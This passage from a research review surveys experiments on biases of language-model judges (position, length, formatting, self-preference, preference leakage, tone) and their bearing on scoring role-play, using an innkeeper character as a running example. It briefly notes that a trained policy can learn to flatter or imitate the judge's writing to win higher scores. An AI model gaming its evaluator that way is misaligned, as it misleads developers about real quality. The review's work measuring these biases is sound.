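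- *Repetition stability* is how often a judge gives its most common answer when it sees exactly the same prompt again.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same reply wins in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* shows the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (always the first reply) through 0 (no overall direction) to +1 (always the later one).

The third measure, preference fairness, gives more weight to one-sided inconsistency. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and is inconsistent on 30, favouring the first reply in 24 and the second in 6. The raw score multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, then subtracts the first reply's result from the second's: 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −18. The raw score can range from −100 to +100, so scaling it to between −1 and +1 gives a preference fairness of −0.18.

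Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, so random variation can't explain much of their inconsistency when the order of replies changes. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer every time a prompt was repeated, but failed to pick the same winner in 24 per cent of pairs when the order changed. Position consistency ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet to 0.57 for Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro. The direction of the bias also varied with the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet showed almost no overall preference on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the later reply on DevBench (0.22). A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that figure to correct its scores on another.

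Four judges also picked the best of three replies on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 with pairs to 0.68 with threes, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline was inevitable because the same reply had to win in three orders instead of two. A judge choosing at random, without ties, would be consistent half the time with pairs and a ninth of the time with threes. The drop still matters for group scoring, where a judge may read sixteen replies at once.

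Shi and colleagues found that the gap in quality between two replies had a strong effect on consistency, whereas the length of the replies or of the whole prompt had very little. However, their measure of the gap depends on the judge's own verdicts. For pairs, they compute

win rate = (consistent wins + half of all ties and inconsistent verdicts) / all comparisons

and define the quality gap as the distance between the win rate and 0.5. If a judge reversed itself on every pair, the win rate would be exactly 0.5 and the gap zero, however different the replies were. A gap of 0.4 is possible only if at least 80 per cent of verdicts are consistent. Some of the relationship is therefore built into the arithmetic. The earlier contrast between Claude-v1 and LLaMA-13B as opponents is free of this problem, since there the gap comes from the choice of models, and it points the same way.

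Two replies in role-play are often similar in quality because different lines can both suit a character, whereas two answers to a sum can usually be told apart by whether they are correct. In training, the same policy also writes all the replies to a dialogue, and Ye and colleagues observed that the scores of such replies fall within a narrow range. The 2023 test with two answers from GPT-3.5 comes close to this situation. Shi and colleagues compared thirty models with one opponent, Vicuna-13B, on MT-Bench, so many of their pairs were probably less evenly matched than two replies from the same policy. Their averages may therefore make the judges look more consistent than they would be in training.

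Newer judges generally show less position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They measured position bias as how far the first reply's share of wins, across both orders, was from 0.5. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69 per cent of Qwen's comparisons.

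This measure misses reversals that cancel out. Minimax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict in 18.1 per cent of pairs when the order changed, compared with 3.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average rate of changed verdicts for the 17 judges with this measurement rose from 9.9 per cent on MT-Bench to 17.3 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers, though Opus and Gemini changed their verdicts slightly less often there. Repeating the same prompt doesn't expose the problem. Qwen 3 8B agreed with its own earlier verdicts more than any other judge but also had the largest position bias.

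Soumik, by contrast, found position biases of at most 0.04 in five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and calls the effect negligible. But the two replies in that test were identical, and the judges could declare a tie. The 2023 judges also declared ties between identical answers, and then made errors when the answers were merely similar. Order still affected verdicts when Soumik tested 400 real MT-Bench pairs. When he recorded a tie wherever the two orders produced different verdicts, GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 14 to 67.

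The cause of position bias is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text, but they didn't test either idea. Telling the judge to ignore order doesn't reliably help. Their standard prompt included this instruction, and GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0 to 62.5 per cent with a simplified prompt that left out this and some other instructions. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a post from the Collective Intelligence Project, a similar instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points when the options were labelled (A) and (B), but it had different effects with other labels.

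### Length

Length bias is harder to test than position bias, because the researcher has to make a reply longer without making it better or worse.

The MT-Bench paper tested judges with a "repetitive list" attack. It took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each item without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3 per cent of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7 per cent. This padding is easy to spot, so GPT-4's result doesn't show how it would treat more natural wordiness.

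Soumik's equal-pair test used subtler filler. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded fifty answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. The bias scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs, so its apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance. In 16 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, but in those 16 the longer text isn't a padded copy of the shorter one, so the two may differ in other ways.

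As a check, he cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 per cent of their length. All five judges preferred the full version at least 88 per cent of the time. So they can recognise a more complete answer, but three of them also favour longer answers when the extra text adds nothing.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues used a handicap test for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases in four groups. *Superficial quality* includes length, attractive formatting, citations, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. *Context* covers cues outside the replies, such as a claim that most people prefer one of them. *Presentation* covers the position of the replies, and *diversity* covers statements of the writer's gender or race.

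The researchers began with 500 human-labelled pairs of replies for each bias. For length, Gemini-2.0-Flash shortened the reply people preferred and lengthened the other, keeping the content otherwise as close to the original as possible. Gemini-2.5-Pro then judged the edited pairs, and the researchers kept only those where its choice still matched the human label. This left 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. For the other superficial-quality biases, such as confidence and flattery, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both replies, weakening the feature in the preferred one and adding it to the other. For the remaining three groups, the researchers edited the context, swapped the order or added a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the better reply.

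The filter removes pairs in which the editing changed which reply was better, but it also removes pairs in which the added length made Gemini-2.5-Pro misjudge which was better. If other judges tend to misjudge the same pairs, the benchmark underestimates their bias.

The researchers tested 18 judges, seven of them reward models. The table gives the bias sensitivity rates of eight of the judges for position, length and formatting, in per cent. The reward models score one reply at a time, so position doesn't apply to them.

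| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5 | 20.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2 | 35.2 | – |

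The lower rates partly reflect verdicts that the edits changed in no consistent direction. Across all twelve biases, 384 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

The two reward models at the bottom of the table were 83.0 and 83.1 per cent accurate on the unedited pairs, but one was more than twice as sensitive to length. A developer who compared only their accuracy wouldn't notice the difference in sensitivity.

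Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute length and formatting biases to preferences that models acquire in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. But both of these reward models build on Llama 3.1 8B, so they share most of their pretraining, and their length rates still differ widely. The researchers themselves credit the Skywork model's robustness to a larger and cleaner set of preference data. This fits the explanation that judges and reward models learn to prefer longer replies from human and machine labels, although the two models may differ in other ways too.

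Norman and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. They found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the two highest scores in Soumik's test. However, they calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length across existing MT-Bench pairs, rather than changing any replies. Every value was below 0.011, which is practically zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

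A correlation like this can't separate length from quality. If the longer replies in a set were slightly worse, a judge with a moderate length bias could still show no correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their one prompt and one measure. The controlled tests are better evidence on whether padding raises a score, even though Soumik's test is small and took all its filler from one model.

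### Formatting

Formatting bias is a preference for features such as headings, lists and bold type when the content is the same. Soumik tested it with fifty pairs of replies that gave the same answer, one formatted in Markdown and one in plain prose, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. The bias scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge except Llama, either formatting had a clearly larger effect than length or there was little sign of either bias.

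Clear formatting may make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared thirty of the pairs themselves. They chose the Markdown version 57 per cent of the time, less often than four of the five judges, which chose it in 73 to 97 per cent of the same pairs. The two people agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs, barely more than chance. Two readers, one of them the author, can't establish what people in general prefer.

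The most relevant results for role-play are those broken down by subject. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred Markdown every time. On creative writing, the Markdown preference scores were +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.10 for Llama, zero for Claude and −0.45 for GPT-4o. Soumik suggests that lists and headings help more in technical answers and that the judges may be responding to a real advantage there. Each score comes from only ten questions, but all five judges had lower scores on creative writing than on mathematics.

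A judge's strong preference for Markdown on assistant tasks doesn't reliably predict how it will score a story or a character's speech. Role-play has its own formatting, such as asterisks around actions and italics for thoughts. A judge could be indifferent to bullet points and still prefer a line of dialogue with "*wipes the counter, not looking up*" to the same line without it. To test this, a researcher would have to separate the effect of the asterisks from that of the action inside them, because readers may learn something about the character from the action.

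### Searching for biases that nobody listed

All these tests depend on someone suspecting a bias first. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, had a language model search for new ones. The system starts with seven known biases and works in rounds:

1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse reply in each pair to appeal to a known bias.
2. The judge picks a winner and explains its choice. Where it is wrong, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more of what attracted it.
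3. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher applies each new bias to a separate test set, JudgeBench. The system keeps the bias if it raises the judge's error rate.

The system found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models over at most four rounds. One was "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. The biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, even though the judges had initially made the fewest mistakes there. The system found fewer biases in the larger Qwen2.5 models.

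The number of biases is probably too high, because the system counts a change as a bias if it increases errors at all, and a harmless change could be counted by chance. The average increase in errors is better evidence that judges have weaknesses outside the usual list. Lai and colleagues also used the system to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder benchmark on which four of five powerful models did no better than random guessing.

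The method could suit role-play, where judges may have biases that nobody has thought to test, such as one towards sighs or tragic backstories. But step 4 requires pairs with a known winner. JudgeBench has them because its questions on code, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning have correct answers. For role-play, a researcher could start with pairs on which readers clearly agree, such as the 172 that Ding and colleagues kept, but the teacher's rewriting might change which reply readers prefer.

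### Do reasoning judges do better?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning at length before answering helps, because the reasoning models o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude-3.7-Sonnet had low overall rates of 10.2 to 12.3 per cent. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't count as a reasoning model, had 12.4 per cent. These models are also much stronger in general than most of the others in the test, so their low rates may not be due to reasoning. The advantage of reasoning models looks most convincing for position, where all three had rates below 10 per cent and Kimi had 25.4 per cent. For length, Kimi did better than two of the three.

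Shi and colleagues tested one early reasoning model, o1-mini. Its position consistency on MT-Bench was 0.76, the same as GPT-4o's and below GPT-4's 0.82. Norman and colleagues tested much newer models but switched off or limited their reasoning to keep the comparison fair. Their results for GPT-5.4 (a position bias of 0.083) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.038) therefore don't show how those models judge with full reasoning.

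A fairer test compares the same judge with and without reasoning. Soumik ran a similar test by asking ordinary judges to analyse the replies step by step before choosing. Formatting bias fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length bias scores rose, from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.06 for Claude. A judge that lists each reply's merits may find more to list in the longer one, though the experiment doesn't establish why the scores rose. Reasoning probably reduces some biases, but developers can't assume that it reduces the preference for length.

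### What carries over to role-play

Most of these results come from assistant tasks. Where the studies include role-play at all, it is usually a small part of an average.

| Study | Features | Role-play items |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Position, length | Ten of 80 questions; separate figure for position only |
| Shi and colleagues | Position | The same ten questions, as one of 22 tasks |
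| Norman and colleagues | Position, length | Included in MT-Bench; results not split by category |
| Soumik | Position, length, formatting | None in the controlled pairs; ten creative-writing questions |
| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | All three, plus nine other biases | General preference data; no separate figure |
| Lai and colleagues | Biases found by a model | None in the test set |

Even the MT-Bench role-play items don't directly test fidelity to a profile. The standard prompt lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors for the judge to consider, but not staying in character. It also includes an instruction not to let length influence the evaluation, although more detail usually takes more words. A judge that followed this prompt could prefer the warm innkeeper without being biased.

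Findings on position bias apply to role-play more directly than those on length or formatting. Coming first doesn't make a reply better for any character, so any effect of order is an error in role-play too. Only the size of the effect is uncertain. It grows when replies are close in quality, so a developer should expect more of it in a group of Hobb's replies than in a typical benchmark.

Length bias has to be defined differently for role-play than for assistant tasks, because the right length depends on the character and the scene. Hobb's line, "Two silver. Pay now. You're gone at dawn," could be padded to "Two silver, and that's the price, two silver. Pay now, before you go up, not after. You're gone at dawn, first light, as soon as the sun's up." The content is almost the same, so in an equal-pair test on assistant tasks the correct verdict would be a tie. But Hobb is curt, so the short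 version is better, and a judge that declares a tie has rated the padded version too highly. If the profile described a lonely man who repeats himself, the padded version would be better. A narrator setting a scene may also need the extra words.

A researcher could allow for this by showing a judge the same two texts under both profiles. If the judge picks the padded version 95 per cent of the time for the lonely man and 5 per cent for the curt one, it is responding to the profile and shows no length bias. If the figures are 95 and 70, the profile has some effect, but the judge still usually prefers the longer reply for a character who should be brief. A test that used only talkative characters would give both judges the same score. A judge that prefers short replies would do well on Hobb but mark down suitably long replies from talkative characters.

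A numbered list is out of place in Hobb's speech but may suit a ship's computer reading out damage reports. Before counting a judge's preference for the list as bias, the researcher has to decide from the character's profile whether the character would speak that way.

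## Experiments on a judge's preference for its own writing, tone and morals

Besides visible features such as padding and bullet points, a judge may respond to subtler traces of the model that wrote a reply. Suppose a GPT model judges two of Hobb's replies, one by a GPT model and one by Claude, and picks the GPT reply. It may have favoured the reply because it recognised its own writing. It may have favoured text that it finds probable, as its own text usually is, without recognising it as its own. Or the GPT reply may simply be better, in which case the verdict is correct and there is no bias. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart if they only count how often a judge picks its own replies.

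### Does the judge recognise its own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether language models can identify their own news summaries and whether they prefer them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each compared pairs of summaries, one written by the judge itself and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the judge had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy.

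They also found that when two models compared their own summaries with each other's, their preferences for their own added up to more than 100 per cent. This is evidence of bias even without human ratings. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a preference score of 70 per cent, GPT-3.5 should give its own 30 per cent if the two judgements are consistent. If GPT-3.5 gives its own 50 per cent instead, at least one of the models favours its own summaries, though the sum doesn't show which.

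To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were over 90 per cent accurate, and the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. But fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could raise both scores. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

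The researchers got more direct evidence by showing the judges the summaries with the authors' names swapped. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

### Is the judge's own text better?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a judge is right to prefer its own answers, using mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which only one answer was correct.

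The models that were better at the tasks were also better judges. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was right 96.6 per cent of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still picked its own 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and only the other model's is right in the remaining four. If it picks its own answer in all of the 96 and in 86 per cent of the four, about 97 per cent of its picks of its own answer are correct.

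The 86 per cent looks like a severe bias, but a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Their measure of bias is

excess = support for the judge's own inferior answer − support for another model's inferior answer

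where support is the probability that the judge gives to choosing that answer over the better one. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1 per cent support and other models' wrong answers about 34 per cent, an excess of 20 points. That figure rests on only 20 problems. Across all 37,448 comparisons in the study, just 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

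The correction even reversed the result for GPT-4 on news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' inferior ones. The samples were again small (59 and 104 pairs), and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

The correction removed 99 per cent of the bias on the mathematics problems, but only 79 per cent on general instructions and 68 per cent on questions about truthfulness, which are more open-ended. Gemma 2 9B still had an excess of 22.9 points on general instructions. Role-play is probably closer to these open-ended tasks than to mathematics. However, the labels for the open-ended tasks came from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), an earlier study of self-preference, which had three other language models vote on the better answer. Any bias those models share would affect the labels too.

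### Strict judges and generous judges

A judge's scores for its own replies also depend on how strict it is in general. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. CALM measures self-preference by dividing the score a judge gives its own answers by the score other models give them. GPT-4-Turbo gave its own answers an average of 6.98 out of ten and the other models gave them 6.38, so it appears to favour itself by 9 per cent. ChatGPT gave its own answers 5.21, while the others gave them 6.25. It may be biased against itself, or it may just mark all answers harshly.

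Rankings and scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a judge favours its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7 per cent of competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, but ranked its answers above only 30.2 per cent of competing ones because they were much weaker.

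For training, the ranking matters more than the raw score, because group-relative training cancels any strictness that applies equally to every reply.

### Does the judge prefer probable text?

A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, given the text before it. *Perplexity* summarises how unexpected a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

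Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gives each token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each a quarter. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. On this account, a judge favours its own text because the text is familiar.

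Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges prefer replies from other models in their own family. They used models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge saw its own replies. Every judge compared replies from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts.

The Qwen judge supported Qwen replies much more than other families' replies, but Qwen's replies were also the strongest. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges scored the same replies. The Qwen judge gave Qwen replies 62.0 per cent support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4 per cent. The Yi judge seemed neutral, giving Yi replies 49.7 per cent, but the other three gave them only 42.1 per cent. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Using human verdicts to control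 for quality did not shrink the effect.

The judges also predicted text from their own family more accurately, assigning its tokens a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. With the other controls in place, coming from the judge's family raised a reply's odds of winning by about 35 per cent. When the researchers also controlled for the probability the judge assigned to the text, the figure fell to about 12 per cent. Predictability therefore accounts for much of the pattern statistically, but Awuni and colleagues don't claim that it is the cause. A family's habits of tone or layout could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to win.

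A preference for probable text could be a particular problem in role-play, even when the judge and the policy are unrelated, because a distinctive character's lines are harder to predict than a generic innkeeper's. Hobb's profile should make curt replies more probable to a judge that takes it into account. How much the preference lowers his scores therefore depends on how much the profile changes the judge's predictions.

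### Removing the writing

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models choose constraints for a story, such as a particular event or setting, without writing the story itself. A judge therefore could not favour its own prose. Ten models each chose 20 constraints from the same list of 200 and repeated the task thirty times. The same models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections still differed by model, and a simple classifier correctly identified the model behind 50.7 per cent of them.

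Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 out of 7 and the rest 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the judges' average preference for their own selections was practically zero.

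They then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher, regardless of the true source. In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label also raised overall scores, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered scores for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues take the result without labels as evidence against the familiarity explanation. This evidence is weak because every selection used sentences from the same list, and the familiarity explanation is mainly about wording. The bias from labels is clearer, and a training script can easily avoid it by presenting the reply anonymously instead of asking a model to score "your previous reply" as Hobb.

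### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model that was trained on the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "student" models against each other.

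The researchers compared the win rate each student got from its own teacher with the average of its win rates from both teachers. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a 60 per cent win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two students.

The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. These are the averages for students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

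| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because the two judges favor similar writing. It grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was also larger for subjective questions than for mathematics.

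The judges recognised their students' answers with accuracy around or below chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4 per cent of the time, so the answers did differ in detectable ways. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and removing their formatting had nearly the same effect. A judge can therefore favour a related model without recognising it, and surface style seems to be much of the reason.

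The 23.6 per cent score came from training the student directly on the teacher's answers. The score was only 5.2 per cent with direct preference optimisation, in which the student learned from the teacher's choices between the student's own answers and never copied the teacher's prose.

### When one family does every job

In role-play, one model family can easily write the training dialogues, play the user and judge the result. For example, a developer might use one GPT model to write a thousand scenes at Hobb's inn, train a small policy on them, and then use a second GPT model to play the traveller and a third to score the conversations.

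The training dialogues pose the clearest risk. The policy learns the GPT model's way of writing an innkeeper as well as anything about Hobb, and the judge may reward both. If the developer then compares this policy with one trained on dialogues from novels, the first could win because its prose is familiar to the judge. The leakage scores come from assistant tasks, so they don't measure how large the advantage would be for Hobb, but the results on subjective questions give little reason to expect it to be smaller than on those tasks.

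Group-relative training can worsen the effect of a judge's preference for its own writing, because a policy can learn to sound more like the judge's model family even if it started from a different one.

The simulated user adds a complication that the leakage experiment didn't include, because the traveller it plays writes perhaps half the text when a judge reads a whole conversation. If the traveller is played by a model from the judge's family, every conversation might look better to the judge, which would matter little when comparing policies that all meet the same traveller. But that model might also respond more fluently to policies that write as it does, and so give them better scenes to play.

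A developer could measure these effects by trying every combination of two model families as dialogue writer, traveller and judge. The useful comparison is between different judges' scores for the same conversations, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues. If the GPT judge ranks the GPT-trained Hobb higher than the other judge does, while human readers see no difference, the family connection is the likely reason. Using judges from several families is one possible remedy.

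### Cheerful and angry answers

A judge might also prefer a pleasant tone, whoever wrote the reply. The CALM study tested this on 500 mathematics and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each question, then rewrote the better one to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing its content. The table shows the percentage of verdicts each judge kept after the rewrite.

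| Judge | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.3 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 68.2 | 27.1 | 36.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 34.3 | 24.3 | 35.5 |
| GLM-4 | 77.0 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.9 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 72.6 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 |

When nothing changed between the two rounds, the judges kept at least 97 per cent of their verdicts, so noise can't explain these figures. When the worse answer was given an angry tone instead, they kept 92 to 99 per cent, as expected if anger only counts against an answer.

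In one example, the question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Claude preferred an answer when it was written plainly, but not when the same answer was written angrily, because the tone "might be off-putting to some users". Both versions correctly said no but wrongly claimed that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, and Claude missed the mistake each time.

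The judges seem, reasonably, to prefer a neutral tone in science answers, not just a polite one. Sad and fearful answers did about as badly as angry ones, and even a cheerful tone made some winning answers lose.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues later tested emotional tone in JudgeBiasBench by making the better reply less emotional and the worse reply more so. The four strongest general-purpose judges abandoned 3.0 to 8.3 per cent of their correct verdicts, compared with 20.6 to 51.4 per cent for four judges fine-tuned for evaluation. This design can detect a judge that rewards emotion but not one that punishes it. The low rates therefore fit with CALM's finding that judges rarely reward an angry answer, but they don't show that newer judges have stopped penalising one.

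The same benchmark's test of flattery may be more relevant to Hobb. The four strongest judges changed 8.1 to 14.8 per cent of their correct verdicts when the worse reply flattered or agreed with the user. Hobb flatters nobody, so a judge with this bias would tend to prefer a version of him that flattered people.

### Rude characters and villains

The experiments on tone don't establish that judges will mark down villains. Anger at someone who asked for help with a sum is a fault in the answer, but Hobb's rudeness is part of his profile, and a judge with that profile in its prompt has a reason to reward it. CALM's collection of prompts includes 100 from a role-play dataset, but its experiments on tone didn't use them.

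A character's manners are also separate from its morals. A judge biased against harsh words would penalise Hobb, who is rude but harmless, but not an innkeeper who welcomes travellers warmly and then poisons them for their purses. A judge biased against wickedness would penalise only the innkeeper.

None of the experiments described here varies a character's morals. Comparing average scores for heroes and villains would not be enough to show that a judge is biased, because models may be worse at playing villains. Lower scores for villains could then be accurate.

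A better experiment would use four innkeepers, one for each combination of polite or rude and harmless or murderous, with profiles of similar length and detail. For each innkeeper, a writer would produce one reply that fits the profile and one that is kinder or more polite than the character should be. For the polite, harmless innkeeper, who has nothing to soften, the second reply would be out of character in some other way. Human readers would first compare the replies in each pair, and the researchers would select pairs so that readers preferred the fitting reply about equally often for all four characters, say 90 per cent of the time. The judge would then see each pair in both orders, with the replies matched for length.

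Suppose the judge picked the fitting reply this often:

| | Harmless | Murderous |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 90% | 70% |
| Rude | 80% | 60% |

In these invented figures, the judge chooses the fitting reply 10 percentage points less often when it is rude and 20 points less often when it involves murder. Readers chose the fitting reply equally often in every case, so the drops would be a bias in the judge. If the second row matched the first, the judge would show no bias against rudeness and would not mark Hobb down for it.

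Refusals need a separate comparison, since none of CALM's twelve biases covers them. The researchers could pair the poisoner's fitting reply with a refusal in which the model leaves the story and declines to play a murderer. They would also need a refusal that stays in the story, such as the poisoner deciding to spare this guest. A judge that prefers only the first refusal to the fitting reply is rewarding the model for leaving the role, whereas a judge that prefers both may just be favoring replies in which the guest lives.

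## Role-play tests with known answers: who is speaking, and whether names matter

The four-innkeeper experiment would need human readers to decide which reply fits each character. Novels and screenplays already record who spoke each line, so a researcher can hide the speaker's name, ask a judge to supply it and mark the answer automatically.

### Naming the speaker

Zhou and colleagues built *PersonaEval* on the argument that a judge can't credibly assess how well a model plays a part if the judge can't work out who is speaking. Each item is a two-turn dialogue. The judge is told who spoke first and is given the reply and a profile of each candidate for the second speaker. It assigns the candidates probabilities that sum to 1, and is correct if the true speaker gets the highest.

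| Track | Source | Items | Candidates | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | 771 English novels | 26,208 | 4 | 69.5% |
| Drama | Chinese screenplays | 1,658 | 4 | 60.3% |
| Expertise | Videos of experts explaining a subject | 699 | 5 | 62.1% |

In the Expertise track, experts talk to people at five levels, from a child to a fellow expert, and the judge has to pick the level. In the other two tracks, the wrong candidates resemble the right one because three embedding models, which turn texts into numbers for comparison, were each used to select the profile closest to the true speaker's. About 92 per cent of the 28,565 items come from novels, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on English fiction.

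Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge, with 68.8 per cent overall, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.8 per cent. GPT-4o, the model that Liao and colleagues used to reward role-play in training, got 40.9 per cent. Guessing would get about 25 per cent. Human volunteers got 90.8 per cent, though on a different selection of items. The true speaker was among Gemini's top two candidates 92.6 per cent of the time.

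The newest models in the comparison date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published scores for later ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes judges make than of how often current judges make them.

### Reasoning and training

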